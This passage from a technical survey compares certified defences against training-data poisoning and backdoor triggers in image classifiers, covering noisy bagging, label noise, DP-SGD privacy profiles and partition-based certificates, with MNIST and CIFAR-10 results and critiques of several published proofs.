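The pairing step does not weaken the certificate if the data always identifies the subsample. This holds for bagging without noise when all examples are distinct, and the method then reproduces the certificate of Jia and colleagues for modified examples. The method also gives the same certificates as BagFlip, whose proof already lets the classifier depend on which examples were drawn.

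### Triggers, labels and other noise

One can also cover a backdoor trigger on the test image by adding noise to that image too and replacing the distance ε√s with √(ε²s + ε_t²), where ε_t is the length of the trigger. In the running example with ε_t = σ, even a subsample without poisoned images now differs by one standard deviation. The total variation bound rises from 0.29 to just over 0.50, so it can't certify anything. The hockey-stick bound still certifies any two-class vote above about 0.915. Its best order is no longer 1, because no block of samples with ratio exactly 1 remains.

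If an attacker can also change labels, the defender can flip labels at random, independently of the image noise. The likelihood ratio is then the label ratio times the image ratio. Since the label ratio takes only a few values, the combined hockey-stick divergence is a weighted sum of Gaussian hockey-stick divergences, each with β divided by one of those values. The label noise need not match the image noise, whereas BagFlip required them to match.

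Rose and Oprea derive similar but less tidy bounds for uniform and Laplace noise. For uniform noise they use a looser bound on the worst attack, and for Laplace noise the program has to integrate numerically.

### Results on images

Each MNIST experiment used 10,000 trained models, and each CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000. Some tests used the two-class subsets MNIST-17 (digits 1 and 7) and CIFAR10-02 (airplanes and birds).

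The clearest gain was over RAB, which adds Gaussian noise to the full training set. On MNIST-17, the attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by an ℓ2 distance of 1. The combined method had a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB's certified accuracy was already zero with 0.5% poisoned.

Two percent of MNIST-17 is 260 images, and changing them all moves the full training set a distance of about 16. The largest σ in the test was 1, so the radius certified from 10,000 votes can't be much more than 3, even if the votes are unanimous. For a subsample of 100 images, the typical distance is only about 1.7, including the trigger.

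The 45% is modest, because with two classes, a classifier that always predicts the more common digit has a certified accuracy of at least 50% at any level of poisoning.

The gain over bagging is limited to small changes. On MNIST, with subsamples of 100 and σ = 0.5, the noise certified considerably more poisoned images than bagging when ε was 1, but at ε = 2 the advantage had almost disappeared. This matches the 4σ row of the calculation above, which corresponds to ε = 2, where the noise lowers the total variation only from 0.63 to 0.62. The hockey-stick bound would in principle certify a vote of 0.9999, but 10,000 models aren't enough to establish one that high.

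Without an attack, bagging was always more accurate than the noisy version. Gaussian noise was the best choice for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Uniform noise was competitive only for ℓ1 changes with less than 1.2% of the training set poisoned. Laplace noise narrowly beat Gaussian noise for ℓ1 changes when 1.5% or more of the set was poisoned.

Label noise improved on bagging only in the two-class tasks. On MNIST-17, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the certificates to 3.5% of the training set. An image remains recognizable when every pixel is slightly wrong, but flipping an example's only label makes the whole example misleading.

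Rose and Oprea say they don't understand well how to divide the randomness between subsampling and noise.

### The cost of the ensemble

The number of models also limits the certificate. Like Jia and colleagues, Rose and Oprea divide the failure probability of 0.001 among all the test images and classes. A unanimous vote of 1,000 models then proves only that p_A is at least about 0.98, while 10,000 models raise this bound to 0.998. In the running example with ε = 2σ, the required vote is 0.96, which leaves little room for disagreement among 1,000 models.

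Small subsamples make such ensembles practical to train. On MNIST, training 10,000 models for 200 passes over 100 images each processes 200 million images, or about 3,300 passes over the full training set. The RAB ensemble used only 20 passes per model, but each model was trained on all 60,000 images, so training processed 12 billion images.

If the training set changes, the certificate requires a new ensemble. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this requirement for flipped labels by using a linear model, but no similar shortcut exists for arbitrary networks trained on noisy subsamples.

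### Certificates from differentially private training

The defender can also add the noise to the training algorithm instead of the data. The standard method is DP-SGD, the kind of training that Ganesh analysed. For each update, it includes each example with a small probability γ, scales any contribution longer than C down to length C, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum. A poisoned example can therefore change the sum by at most C. The resulting certificate is measured in the number of examples added or removed, and it holds whatever those examples contain.

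Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy differently, to analyse noise on a test input. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) points out that such noise doesn't make training private, whereas certificates against poisoning need a private training algorithm.

In 2019, Ma and colleagues used private training to certify a model's overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues extended this to individual predictions in 2023, with a bound based on the Rényi divergence. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena and colleagues, reports an error in Liu and colleagues' proof. The proof assumes that r changed examples together move an update by at most C, but C is the limit for each example, so together they can move it by up to rC.

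The corrected Rényi bound is valid but pessimistic because it treats every batch that contains any changed example as if it contained all r. With 50 changed examples, batches of 128 from MNIST and σ = 3, about 10% of batches contain at least one changed example. The bound uses a shift of 17 noise standard deviations for each of these batches, although most contain only one changed example and shift by at most a third of a standard deviation.

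Saxena and colleagues replace the Rényi divergence with the hockey-stick family. Privacy researchers know this family as the privacy profile and have already worked out how to compute it for DP-SGD. Let δ(β) be the largest value of P(E) − β·P′(E) over all events, which is the same divergence in the opposite direction. The answer is safe if

max over β of (p_A − δ(β))/β + max over β of (1 − p_B − δ(β))/β > 1.

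The first term is the share of the vote that the winner is guaranteed to keep, and the second is the share guaranteed not to go to the runner-up.

DP-SGD makes thousands of updates, each with its own likelihood ratio. The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and a program computes the distribution of their sum numerically. For R changed examples, it checks all R + 1 ways to divide them into additions and removals. Saxena and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight when the classifier is a black box. However, the calculation assumes that every noisy update is visible. A finished model contains only their combined effect, so it may be more robust than the certificate guarantees.

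The Gaussian formula reappears here as an approximation. Each changed example takes part in a share γ of the updates, so R of them shift an average update by at most γRC, against noise of σC. Over T updates this amounts to a distance of γR√T/σ standard deviations. For two classes, the radius is then roughly

R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/(γ√T).

Saxena and colleagues find that DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise when σ/γ is large, as it was in their tests. Under this approximation, with σ = 3 and eight passes over MNIST in batches of 128, a 99% vote would cover about 53 added or removed images, but the actual guarantee comes from the numerical profile. Both the estimate and the guarantee shrink as training continues, because each pass exposes the model to the poisoned examples again.

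Saxena and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the training images so that the certificates improve when the changes are small. They multiply the privacy profile by the total variation between two Gaussians at distance r, where r is the limit on the change to each image. The proof supports this only if r limits the combined change to all the altered images. If an attacker moves 100 images by 0.1 standard deviations each, the original and altered training sets are one standard deviation apart. The multiplier should then be 0.38, but the stated rule gives 0.04. The certificates for several slightly altered images are therefore unproven.

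Another of their results does give a backdoor certificate in closed form. Take Levine and Feizi's partition of the training set into N groups, each with its own model, and add Gaussian noise to the test image. If the attacker inserts or deletes R training examples, a randomly chosen model is unaffected with probability at least u = 1 − R/N. The problem then has the same structure as masked text combined with a noisy image, and for a majority vote the certified ℓ2 radius of the trigger is

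σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_A)/u) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2u))).

With 100 groups, σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, 20 insertions or deletions reduce the radius from 1.16 to 0.96. The formula exists because the certificate treats a poisoned group as completely lost, which leaves only one Gaussian distance. For the same reason, the certificate, like that of bagging, is no stronger when the changes to the training images are small.

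Private training takes the most computation per model of these methods. Saxena and colleagues trained on the full dataset and used 50 altered copies of each image to recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise. With eight passes over MNIST, one model processes 24 million images, compared with 20,000 for a model trained on a noisy subsample of 100. The defender still has to train many such models to estimate the vote. Saxena and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the certificate holds only if nobody has poisoned that network. Rose and Oprea trained all their models from scratch.
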